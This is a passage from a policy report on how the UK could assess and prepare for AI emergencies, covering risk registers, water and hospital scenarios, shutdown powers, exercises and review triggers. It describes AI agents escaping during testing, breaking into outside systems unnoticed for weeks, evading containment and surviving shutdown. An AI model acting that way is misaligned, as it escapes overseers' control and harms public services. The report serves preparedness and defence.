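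It is also unclear whether the departments for water, health and energy learned more than the public did. They have to decide how urgently to replace old equipment, and the dates they have to go by are very different. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what they found, have brought forward their own move to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, and Canada's is 2031. The gap may simply reflect that an AI company can update its software much faster than a water company can replace hundreds of old controllers. But a planner who knows only that the discovery is "valid" can't tell whether 2030 is soon enough.

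AI is only the origin of this risk. The solution is to replace the encryption, which organisations already had to do because of quantum computers. The register should therefore treat AI as a driver and score the risk under the cyber entries. A separate AI entry would add little, but someone still has to make sure that the owners of the cyber entries are told.

### A test for siloing

An auditor can check for siloing without understanding AI by choosing one scenario from DSIT's AI register, preferably one that would disrupt hospitals or the water supply, and asking for the following evidence.

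1. **A copy from the other department.** Ask the health or water officials, not the AI team, to produce the scenario. If they have never seen it, the remaining questions hardly matter.
2. **One score.** Find the NSRA entry that carries the score for the event. If there isn't one, ask who decided that and why. If there are two, ask which one ministers use.
3. **A conversion.** Give two officials the AI team's impact score and ask each to convert it to the national scale. They should get the same answer.
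4. **A change.** Ask for an assumption that the AI team changed because of something a hospital or water company told it, and another that changed in the opposite direction. Minutes of a meeting aren't enough, because people can meet every month without learning anything from each other.
5. **A name.** Ask each department separately who would lead in the first hour. Different answers are a failure, even if every department has a written plan.
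6. **Two dates.** Take the last important AI finding and compare the date the specialists learned of it with the date the affected department did. If the second date is the day the story reached the newspapers, the department is relying on journalists to warn it.

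## From register entry to plans, capabilities and exercises

A risk's place on the matrix helps ministers decide what needs a plan, but planners cannot work out from a score of 4 how many water tankers to keep. They go back to the scenario and list the demands it would put on responders, such as how many people would lose their water supply and for how long. They then compare those demands with what responders could provide.

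### Planning assumptions and the capabilities assessment

In the UK, the National Resilience Planning Assumptions set out the worst cases that responders should be ready for. The casualty figure comes from the single worst scenario, so an AI scenario would change a figure like that only if it were worse than every other scenario on that measure. The illustrative attack on three water companies probably wouldn't raise the number of people who might lose their water, since the register already includes a catastrophic loss of drinking water. But it could add a demand on responders that no other scenario includes, such as running treatment works by hand for four months.

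A capability is the combination of people, equipment and plans that meets one of these demands. For example, suppose each of the 300,000 people without running water needs 10 litres a day (the supply figures here are invented). The company then has to deliver 3 million litres a day. A tanker that holds 20,000 litres and makes three trips a day delivers 60,000, so the company needs 50 tankers. It owns 20 and has agreements to borrow 40 from its neighbours, which would be enough if only this company were attacked. In the scenario, the hackers are attacking the neighbours too, so they keep their tankers. This leaves the company 30 short and able to supply only 120,000 people.

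AI contributes to this shortage through the attack on the neighbouring companies, which a planner would discover only by asking where the borrowed tankers come from. Agreements with companies further away might close the gap at a lower cost than buying 30 new tankers. The UK Government warns in its 2026 guide that the standard response to a water outage may be overwhelmed if hundreds of thousands of customers lose their supply or the outage lasts for weeks. Officials might then consider moving people to areas that still have water.

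The government compares its preparedness with the planning assumptions in the National Capabilities Assessment. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities. For the first time, the government set up a dedicated "red team" to look for faults in the assessment, with support from the Government Office for Science. The assessment is internal. The Cabinet Office says it is acting on "systemic findings", but its public account doesn't name the capabilities or describe the findings, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them concerns AI.

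A red team could be particularly useful for AI risks because so many plans depend on help from elsewhere. Its members could ask each water company whether it would still lend tankers if it were under attack too.

The United States also plans by capability. A 2011 presidential directive led to a National Preparedness Goal that defines core capabilities and sets priorities for federal grants, training and exercises, according to CNA's *Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (2026). CISA's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) Comprehensive Preparedness Guide* page describes assessments that measure risk and capability together and whose results go into National Preparedness Reports. Measuring both is more informative than measuring either alone, since a severe risk with a good plan may need less money than a moderate risk without one.

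### What the two illustrative scenarios would require

Most of what responders would need in the water attack has nothing to do with AI. The agent scenario is more mixed.

| Need | AI-assisted attack on water companies | AI agent that its operator can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | | |
| Emergency water | 300,000 people for up to nine days | Little or none |
| Backup communications | Links between the control room and staff at each site | Links between hospitals, councils and government while cloud services are down |
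| Public information | Telling 400,000 people to boil their water | Explaining which services still work and how to pay for things |
| Working by hand | Pumps and treatment works, for months | Paper records in a third of hospitals |
| **Specific to AI** | | |
| Detecting the incident | Staff lose control of the pumps, so they know at once | Nobody notices for 12 days |
| Reaching developers and cloud providers | Helpful if the hackers use a company's model, because it could close their account | Essential |
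| Restricting a model or service | Of limited use, since the hackers could switch models | Essential, but could do serious harm itself |
| Restoring dependent systems | Much like recovery from any cyber attack | Somebody has to decide when it is safe to reconnect |

The government has recently used or invested in some of the general capabilities. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office sent two emergency alerts to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly during a storm. Planners could also use emergency alerts to tell people to boil their water. The government is also upgrading a backup voice system that covers 47 sites.

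AI can also make a general capability harder to use. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports a warning from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security that people use AI tools to spread conspiracy theories and incite violence after terror attacks and other crises. The Centre's researchers wanted clear protocols for the government's response. In the water attack, the hackers' use of AI on the pumps made no difference to the people handing out bottles, but a convincing fake message that the tap water was safe could make people ill. Officials would need a way to prove quickly which message was theirs.

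### Detecting and containing an AI incident

Governments have much less to build on for the needs specific to AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation study, found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or what the best warning signs would be. Detection relies mainly on developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards, with few independent checks. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use, and people can modify openly available models with little oversight.

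They found a similar gap in escalation. Companies' safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a risk, and there is no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A developer that discovered its agent had escaped could therefore spend two days deciding whether this was a software bug or a matter for the government.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a severity scale that could help planners. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and there are few ways to contain widespread harm. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases. If so, planners could attach an action to each level, perhaps a phone call to the AI Security Institute at one level and a meeting of ministers at a higher one. The scale would be much less useful if an agent went from causing a minor incident to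 causing a national one overnight.

In the illustrative scenario, three days pass between the developer's discovery and the cloud provider's shutdown. If the developer had to report its discovery the same day, hospitals would have those three days to print appointment lists and move urgent tests forward, which could save lives. A reporting duty wouldn't recover the 12 days before anyone noticed.

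*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a mandatory scheme for incidents that occur after a model's public release. The illustrative agent escapes during testing, as the real agents did in 2026, so this scheme would not cover it. Somani and colleagues recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI risks as well as incidents, along with disclosure channels and protection for employees who raise concerns.

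Containment is the least developed part. Somani and colleagues say that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and that containment measures may fail if an AI system has gained control of many resources before anyone detects it. They advise developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures and to support more research on containment. The advice is sensible, but planners can't include a containment method in an emergency plan until someone finds one that works.

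Gruetzemacher (2026) noted that researchers had written a great deal about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do afterwards. His framework pairs response, which means containing and neutralising the system, with resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions so that a failure does less damage. A government can make progress on resilience now, because measures such as preparing a hospital to work on paper for five days help whether or not anyone solves containment.

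This is a change from RAND's 2024 catastrophic risk assessment, which listed "not applicable" under response and recovery for AI. It is closer to the approach of Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), who borrowed from counter-terrorism, cyber security and pandemic planning because experts in those fields also prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing. Loss of control was one of their three scenarios for the US government.

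Restricting a model or shutting down a service could itself cause an emergency. In the illustrative scenario, the provider's shutdown sends hospitals back to paper. Suppose the shutdown causes 25 deaths, and that without it copies of the agent might spread to two more providers, whose failures would cause 25 deaths each. Ignoring other harms, the shutdown reduces expected deaths only if the chance of that spread is above 50%. Officials might have a few hours to estimate this probability, which nobody has measured, so it would help to decide beforehand what evidence would justify a shutdown and which hospitals to warn.

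### Who could order a shutdown

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the think tank that had criticised the 2023 register, argued in September 2025 that the UK government lacked the powers it would need in an AI crisis. Its report made 34 proposals, according to TIME. They would give the government emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. CLTR also wanted companies to be required to report serious incidents and to take part in regular tests of the country's readiness. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker, groups the proposals under anticipation, prevention, preparation and response, a framework modelled on the UK's approach to biological security.

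Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the CLTR report, told TIME that ministers might pull levers in an emergency and find they were "not really attached to anything". He presented preparedness as a policy for a world in which companies deploy more dangerous models more widely than anyone would ideally want. This makes it useful to a country like Britain, which has limited influence over American developers. But that limited influence also weakens emergency powers over developers abroad. A minister could order a company to restrict its model for British customers, but might be able to do little about copies running in another country.

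The government does not seem to have published a direct reply to CLTR or RAND. The closest is Narayan's parliamentary answer of March 2026 about preparing for loss of control, which mentioned neither report. The minister said the government would legislate on AI where evidence showed serious gaps. In a House of Lords exchange in June 2026, the government defended its reliance on regulators in each sector, on the grounds that they know their own risks best, and said basic security measures would make many of the new models less effective as weapons. This argument is good in the case of the water attack, where a well-protected company might keep control of its pumps. It is weaker in the case of the agent, which disrupts hospitals, banks and councils through one cloud provider.

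China has instead started with written guidance. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the country's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had released a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI services by December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025. The guide doesn't prove that anyone could contain a serious incident, but companies at least know in advance that the government expects them to have a plan.

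Britain has general emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which defines an emergency mainly by its effects. An event counts if it threatens serious damage to human welfare, including loss of life and disruption to money, water, energy, communications, transport or health services. War and terrorism count if they threaten serious damage to the country's security. Both illustrative scenarios would easily meet this definition, and nobody would have to prove that AI was the cause.

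Part 2 of the Act lets the government make temporary emergency regulations without asking Parliament first. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) describes a "triple lock" on this power:

- An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen.
- The measures are necessary and urgent for preventing, controlling or reducing its effects.
- The regulations are appropriate and proportionate.

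The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days, though the government can then make new ones. In the illustrative scenario, the emergency lasts about eight weeks from the shutdown, because 30 quiet days have to pass before anyone declares it over. The government would therefore need a second set of regulations when nobody had seen the agent for several days, and ministers would have to persuade Parliament that the powers were still necessary and urgent.

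No government has used Part 2. Governments normally use laws written for one sector, such as energy or water supply, and the Cabinet Office tells planners not to assume that emergency regulations will be available. This is the best support for CLTR's case, because officials dealing with the water attack would have a law made for water emergencies, while those dealing with an AI agent might have to fall back on the general powers in Part 2 and draft regulations as the agent spread.

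A specific law would also let companies prepare. If a cloud provider knew what the government could order, it could build the technical means to comply and tell officials beforehand which customers a shutdown would cut off. But a narrow law might not cover the incident that happens, while the 2004 Act would still apply. The Covid-19 Inquiry suggested a use for both when it asked the government to consider Part 2 of the Act as a temporary framework early in a serious emergency, until Parliament could pass something more specific.

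The government is now reviewing the Act and should report in March 2027. It collected views from July to October 2026. It asked about responders, infrastructure and emergency powers without mentioning AI, but one question was whether the Act should cover more infrastructure companies, which would be an opportunity to propose including cloud providers.

In June 2026 an MP told the House of Commons that Britain couldn't "pull the plug" on its own data centres in an AI emergency (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). The MP had proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to create a last-resort power to shut down British data centres, covering AI-driven cyber attacks and superintelligent AI that uses those centres. According to TechRound, operators would have to hold emergency exercises and be technically able to comply with an order.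 They would get notice where possible and could challenge a decision in the High Court.

The duty to run exercises may be the most valuable part of this proposal, because an operator would find out which hospitals it could keep running. The power to shut down wouldn't help if the copies were abroad. Ministers could also use it too broadly, since closing a whole data centre is simpler than finding one agent among thousands of customers' programs.

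### Exercises

An exercise can show whether a plan works before people's lives depend on it. The UK's Exercise PEGASUS, which the Cabinet Office calls the country's largest national pandemic exercise, had three core days and involved government departments, the devolved governments, local resilience forums, businesses and charities. Its initial findings shaped a new pandemic strategy, published in March 2026, and a full report is due this winter. The next large exercise, in 2027, will test home defence, with participants from local responders up to ministers.

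The government doesn't mention AI in its description of either exercise. The 2027 exercise could easily include it, because a hostile state attacking British infrastructure would presumably use AI. But that would only test how the government responds to AI as an attacker's tool, not whether it could deal with an AI agent that no state controlled.

RAND has run exercises closer to that problem, called *Day After AGI* (artificial general intelligence). Participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They receive a scenario that is both an acute crisis and a sign of how far AI has advanced, and must recommend what the government should do. Such an exercise can expose disagreements among senior officials that would waste hours in a real crisis. However, RAND's exercises are think-tank simulations and don't test practical readiness, such as whether a hospital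 can find its paper forms.

A national exercise on the agent scenario could be fairly cheap. Officials could tell hospitals and councils that their cloud services had failed and withhold the cause for the first day. A second group would try to reach the foreign developer on its real out-of-hours number. A third would ask the cloud provider which public services a shutdown would cut off. If the developer took nine hours to answer, or the provider didn't know, the government would have found a problem it could fix that month.

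### The all-hazards approach in an IT outage

The global IT outage of July 2024 is a useful test of the all-hazards approach. A faulty update caused many organisations to lose the same software at once, much as they might in a cyber attack or if a widely used AI model failed.

The immediate response to an outage like this hardly depends on the cause. Passengers on a grounded flight need information, food and perhaps somewhere to sleep, whether the cause is a bad update, a hacker or an AI system. Office staff without email need another way to reach each other. A plan based on these common consequences is useful from the first hour, before anyone knows the cause.

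To prevent another outage, however, engineers have to know the cause. Better defences against hackers would not stop a faulty update. Engineers could install each update on a few machines first, but if the update fixes a security flaw, the delay leaves the other machines exposed to attackers for longer. AI could make that choice harder. If researchers use it to find more flaws like the two in PHP, organisations will have to install more patches in a hurry, and a rushed patch can also cause an outage.

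The cause also matters during recovery, which is where a pure all-hazards plan could go wrong. If a security patch breaks a system, removing the patch may restore it but also reopens the flaw. That may be a reasonable risk for a few hours on a quiet network, but it is dangerous if attackers are already trying to get in. If the cause is an escaped AI agent, staff could restore hospital records from a backup and lose them again because a copy of the agent was still on the network. Responders can begin without knowing the cause, but someone needs to find it before they reconnect anything important.

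### Local responders and private operators

The Civil Contingencies Act divides responders into two groups. Category 1 responders, such as the police, fire and ambulance services, have to assess risks and plan for emergencies. Category 2 responders, such as utilities and transport operators, have lighter duties, mainly to cooperate and share information. Local resilience forums bring the two groups together, but the Cabinet Office explains that a forum isn't a legal body and can't give its members orders.

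The local police or fire service usually leads the response, and councils then lead the recovery. This works well when the emergency is local. In the agent scenario, a chief constable could coordinate hospitals and councils across the county but would have no authority over the cloud provider. If all 38 English forums rang the provider separately, they would make matters worse. National officials should deal with the provider and tell the forums what they learn.

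The forums can prepare for the local effects. Since 2024, the government has been assessing their capabilities, including those for cyber incidents, telecoms failures, disruption to water supply, and evacuation and shelter. This work has helped departments find gaps between local and national plans. For AI, a forum could ask each member which services would stop if its cloud provider failed. It might learn that the council plans to check on vulnerable residents through a phone system run by the same provider. A printed list of addresses and volunteers with cars would solve that problem.

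Private operators have more control over their own dependence on AI. In its guide, the UK Government asks infrastructure companies to understand what they rely on and to consider how their plans would work if several emergencies, such as power and water outages, happened together. A company could extend this to AI by switching a model off for an afternoon and timing how long staff take to do the work by hand. A written plan to fall back on manual work is of very little use if the people who used to do it have left.

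How much government should require of these companies is still debated. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was at report stage in the Commons in May 2026, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. In evidence to Parliament, the campaign group PauseAI UK objected that the bill would let the government designate critical suppliers without giving them matching baseline duties, and so would not address the danger of many organisations relying on one supplier. The Cabinet Office is also piloting an index of how well critical infrastructure can withstand cyber attacks, which could at least show where the weak points are.

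Organisations usually deal with this kind of dependence by paying for a second supplier, and in the agent scenario those that have one keep operating. But a hospital that buys two triage services may not know that both run on the same AI model, and it could lose both at once. Buyers should ask which model each service runs on before they count the second as a backup.

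## Updating the assessment and checking it from outside

Plans for an AI emergency depend on assumptions about what AI systems can do and who relies on them. Both change quickly, whereas a flood planner can use the same river records for years. In the AI Security Institute's tests, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete has been doubling every five months. If that continues, the tasks will be about five times as long at each annual review as at the one before.

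### Rolling updates and the 2027 method

The Cabinet Office now updates individual risks in the NSRA on a rolling basis. A risk whose impact rises substantially becomes a priority for national exercises. The public register still comes out in editions, which the UK Government says it publishes "at appropriate intervals", and the last interval was 18 months. The 2026 edition appeared weeks before Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Officials could revise the classified assessment straight away, but businesses have to wait for the next public edition.

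Rolling updates work well for risks that have little to do with each other. They work less well for AI, which affects many entries. Suppose the water department revises its cyber entry in March, a much better hacking tool appears in June, and the Home Office revises the entry on police systems in September. Only the police score would account for the new tool, so the difference a minister saw between the two scores would mostly reflect when they were revised. This is another reason for owners to revise all the affected entries together.

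They also need a regular deadline. Gideon Henderson, then chief scientific adviser at the environment department, told the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that continuous assessment is necessary, but that without a regular repeat it "does not force action" (*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, 2021).

The government is also reviewing the NSRA's method and will start applying what it learns in 2027. The Cabinet Office says the options under review include multiple scenarios for each risk, which three current or former government chief scientific advisers suggested to the Lords committee in 2021. This could help a lot with AI. The owner of the loss-of-control risk could write one scenario in which the operator stops every copy of an agent and another in which some copies survive. But each scenario would need its own score, because a single dot for several scenarios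 would hide the disagreement that the extra scenarios were written to show.

The Cabinet Office, which commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* in 2021, has also begun work on a pilot with the academy. The pilot will test the academy's idea of comparing a risk's impact with the country's preparedness for it.

### An AI entry that may have to last until 2029

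The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which contains the government's main public assessment of AI, is updated on a much slower schedule. In his foreword, McFadden wrote that the risks were evolving "every hour, every day", but he promised only that a new analysis would appear before the end of the Parliament, which could be as late as summer 2029.

Four years is too long between updates on AI, though it is reasonable for an ageing population, another of the 26 chronic risks. The delay matters particularly because risk owners must now use the analysis whenever they update an acute risk. An official revising the water entry in 2028 could be working from a description of AI written in 2025. Owners can consult newer evidence, but the government could simply revise the four pages on AI and leave the other 25 risks unchanged.

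Those pages were already dated when they came out. Eight of the AI entry's 14 footnotes cite sources from 2023 or earlier, and the four that cite 2025 sources all cite government strategies and announcements. The Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science even described a 2023 figure for growth in computing power as current.

The table compares the entry's main statements with what had happened by early December 2026.

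| Statement or expectation, July 2025 | What had happened by December 2026 | How well it held up |
|---|---|---|
| AI can generate content, pass exams and make images from text | AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests | Far out of date |
| AI may outpace safety measures | Developers had missed some of those break-ins for weeks or months | Well |
| AI may increase cyber attacks and help less skilled attackers | The Prime Minister had reported evidence that AI assisted an attack on a ministry | Well on attacks; unclear on less skilled attackers |
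| AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust | The Cabinet Office had reported that deepfakes were spreading fake news faster than ever | Plausible, but this doesn't measure mistrust |
| Somebody may use frontier AI to design a bioweapon | One developer had found an eleven-month gap in its filters | Unresolved: a gap in the filters isn't evidence of an attempt |
| The number of jobs that AI will destroy or create is uncertain | The government still listed jobs among its concerns | No forecast to test |
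| An AI arms race may make global agreement harder | US intelligence agencies had reported that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Well on the race; unclear on agreement |

The entry was right about the direction of most of these changes, but this is weak evidence of foresight because nearly every expectation was that something "could" or "may" happen, with no date or amount. It matters more that officials didn't discuss AI agents or include a scenario for loss of control. By March 2026, eight months later, Narayan was telling Parliament that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative effects on society and national security, but the entry hadn't been updated to reflect this change in the government's view.

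The next version should include a few predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For example, officials might give a 60% chance that, within a year, a public body will report a cyber attack carried out mostly by AI. A single wrong prediction would prove little, but after 20 predictions officials would have some idea whether they were consistently underestimating or overestimating the risks.

### Four triggers for an early review

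Risk owners also need to know when to revise an assessment ahead of schedule, so the government could agree a list of triggers in advance. Whenever one occurred, the owner would have 30 days to change the scenario or score, or to record why neither needed to change. The AI team at the science department should decide whether a trigger has occurred, because a risk owner may have an incentive to overlook one.

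**A model passes a capability threshold in testing.** For cyber attacks, the threshold could be a fourfold increase in the length of the tasks that models reliably complete, which would happen about every ten months at the recent pace. Another could be testers running out of tasks hard enough to show a model's limits, as METR did with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. That result would have required the owners of the cyber entries to check their estimates of uplift a month before the new register came out.

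**A serious incident occurs.** The trigger could be an AI agent entering an outside organisation's systems without permission. Anthropic's discovery of such incidents in late July 2026 would have qualified. The owner of the loss-of-control risk could then have treated the first step of the scenario as having happened. The estimate for surviving copies would have stayed the same, since the incidents provided no evidence that any copies had survived.

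But a trigger can't work until somebody notices the incident, which took months in some of these cases. It also can't work if the developer notices and tells nobody, which is a good argument for requiring developers to report incidents.

**A critical service starts to depend on AI.** Suppose the health department sets the threshold at 30 hospitals using the same model to rank emergency patients. It is hard to say whether any such threshold was passed in 2026, because there is no public count and purchase records would miss tools that staff use without approval.

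The government would therefore have to start counting before this trigger could work. The effort would be worthwhile because dependence usually grows over months, giving planners more warning than an incident would.

**A safeguard turns out to be weak.** The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters would have been one reason for a review. The chats involved were with contractors, so the owner of the biological attack entry might have left the score alone, but would have had to check whether it was based on the filters always being on. The cryptographic weaknesses that became public in December 2026 would have called for a much wider review. Every owner of a cyber entry would have had to check which essential systems relied on older encryption, even though the agencies hadn't named the vulnerable algorithms.

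These triggers would have led to at least four reviews of AI-related entries between June and December. If each one meant a new scenario and another expert panel, owners would soon look for reasons to ignore them. Most reviews should take an afternoon and produce a page of notes. Regular reviews would still be necessary, because AI could change a risk gradually without setting off a trigger.

### Who checks the assessors

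Triggers would make assessments more current, but not necessarily correct. In 2021 the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning found that too few outsiders were able to spot errors. Its members had read the less highly classified version of the NSRA and thought much of it should be public. Some of the agencies meant to check the assessment of natural hazards didn't have the security clearance to read all of it.

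The committee also heard that assigning each risk to a lead department was sound in principle, but that these departments tended to plan alone. One witness said that the Department for Education had no specific policy for responding to a pandemic, because that risk belonged to the health department. The official in charge described the Cabinet Office's approach as "carrot rather than stick". The office couldn't force departments to work together, and it didn't formally audit their plans.

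The Cabinet Office now shares the lead on whole-system risks, such as pandemics. It has also written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for taking over the response. This should help with the problem at the Department for Education, but only for risks that officials have already recognised as catastrophic.

The UK Government had set up five expert groups by July 2025 and planned three more. The subjects it named were human welfare, behavioural science, security, essential services, economics and vulnerable people. These groups should be good at judging how many people an AI emergency would hurt, but they may be much less able to judge whether copies of an AI agent could survive a shutdown. The government should add outside AI specialists and publish their financial interests, since many of the people who know AI models best work for the companies that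 make them.

The Covid-19 Inquiry called for a permanent statutory body to check the country's preparedness. The government refused and instead promised panels of outside experts, who would read plans, interview officials and recommend improvements. It said it would publish their conclusions, subject to security classification.

In a pilot in December 2025, independent experts carried out a structured review and produced a report with recommendations, according to the Scottish Government's progress update *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026). The full panels were supposed to start work in April 2026, but in July the Cabinet Office was still refining the process before the launch.

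These panels will review the NSRA's whole-system risks one at a time, so they won't examine loss of control unless the NSRA already treats it as a whole-system risk. The same problem arose in 2010, when ash from an Icelandic volcano closed airports across Europe and neither of the government's first two public registers had mentioned volcanoes. Each panel should therefore have to name one serious risk that isn't on the list. It should also ask how AI would change the plans it is reviewing, such as those for a national power cut.

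The Lords committee admitted that Parliament had been too passive. It recommended a yearly debate on the NSRA and a committee of both Houses with access to the classified text. Ministers now make an annual statement on risk and resilience, and the 2026 statement accompanied the new register (Defence Online, 2026).

MPs can still struggle to get a specific answer. In a June 2026 debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, one MP asked where the energy crisis caused by events in the Strait of Hormuz sat on the register. The minister promised to get back to her with specifics.

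Select committees can ask for more detail. In July 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (2026) sent the chair of the Treasury Committee a letter about frontier AI models, and the committee published it in September. But each committee mostly covers its own department. The Treasury Committee might ask what an AI failure would do to banks without asking whether the same failure would shut down a hospital's computers. A joint committee with access to the NSRA could ask both questions.

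### What to keep secret

The government describes the 2026 register as "transparent by default", but it has good reasons to withhold parts of an AI scenario. Details such as which water treatment plants can't be run by hand could help a hostile state. Developers may also share less evidence about their models if they expect it to be published.

Local responders rarely need those details. To prepare for the illustrative agent scenario, a council needs to know only that cloud services could be unavailable for 36 hours and unreliable for three weeks. The Lords committee recommended a similar division in 2021, saying that even when the government has to withhold its analysis of a threat, it should tell local resilience forums enough to prepare for the consequences.

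The forums can use the classified NSRA, but they may never see the loss-of-control scenarios that Jarvis mentioned if the government keeps these only in the science department's AI risk register.

Some companies need to know more than a council does. A cloud provider can't test whether it could isolate an escaped agent unless somebody tells it how the agent might behave. The government could brief a few cleared staff at each such company, but those staff would need the authority to order changes without sharing the secret information with everyone who carried them out. Most companies would need only the public version, but they would have to know it exists. A representative of the supply chain industry told the Lords committee that they had been unaware the government had a risk register.

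If officials publish only a scenario's consequences and remove its cause, readers can't judge whether it is plausible, and a hospital manager may not spend money preparing for an unexplained 36-hour outage. That may be acceptable for attacks, where publishing the cause could help an attacker. Secrecy is harder to justify for loss of control, because there may be no attacker to learn from the scenario, and outside researchers could correct its technical assumptions. It is easier to justify for the detailed plan for shutting an agent down, which a hostile state could exploit and an agent with internet access might be able to read.
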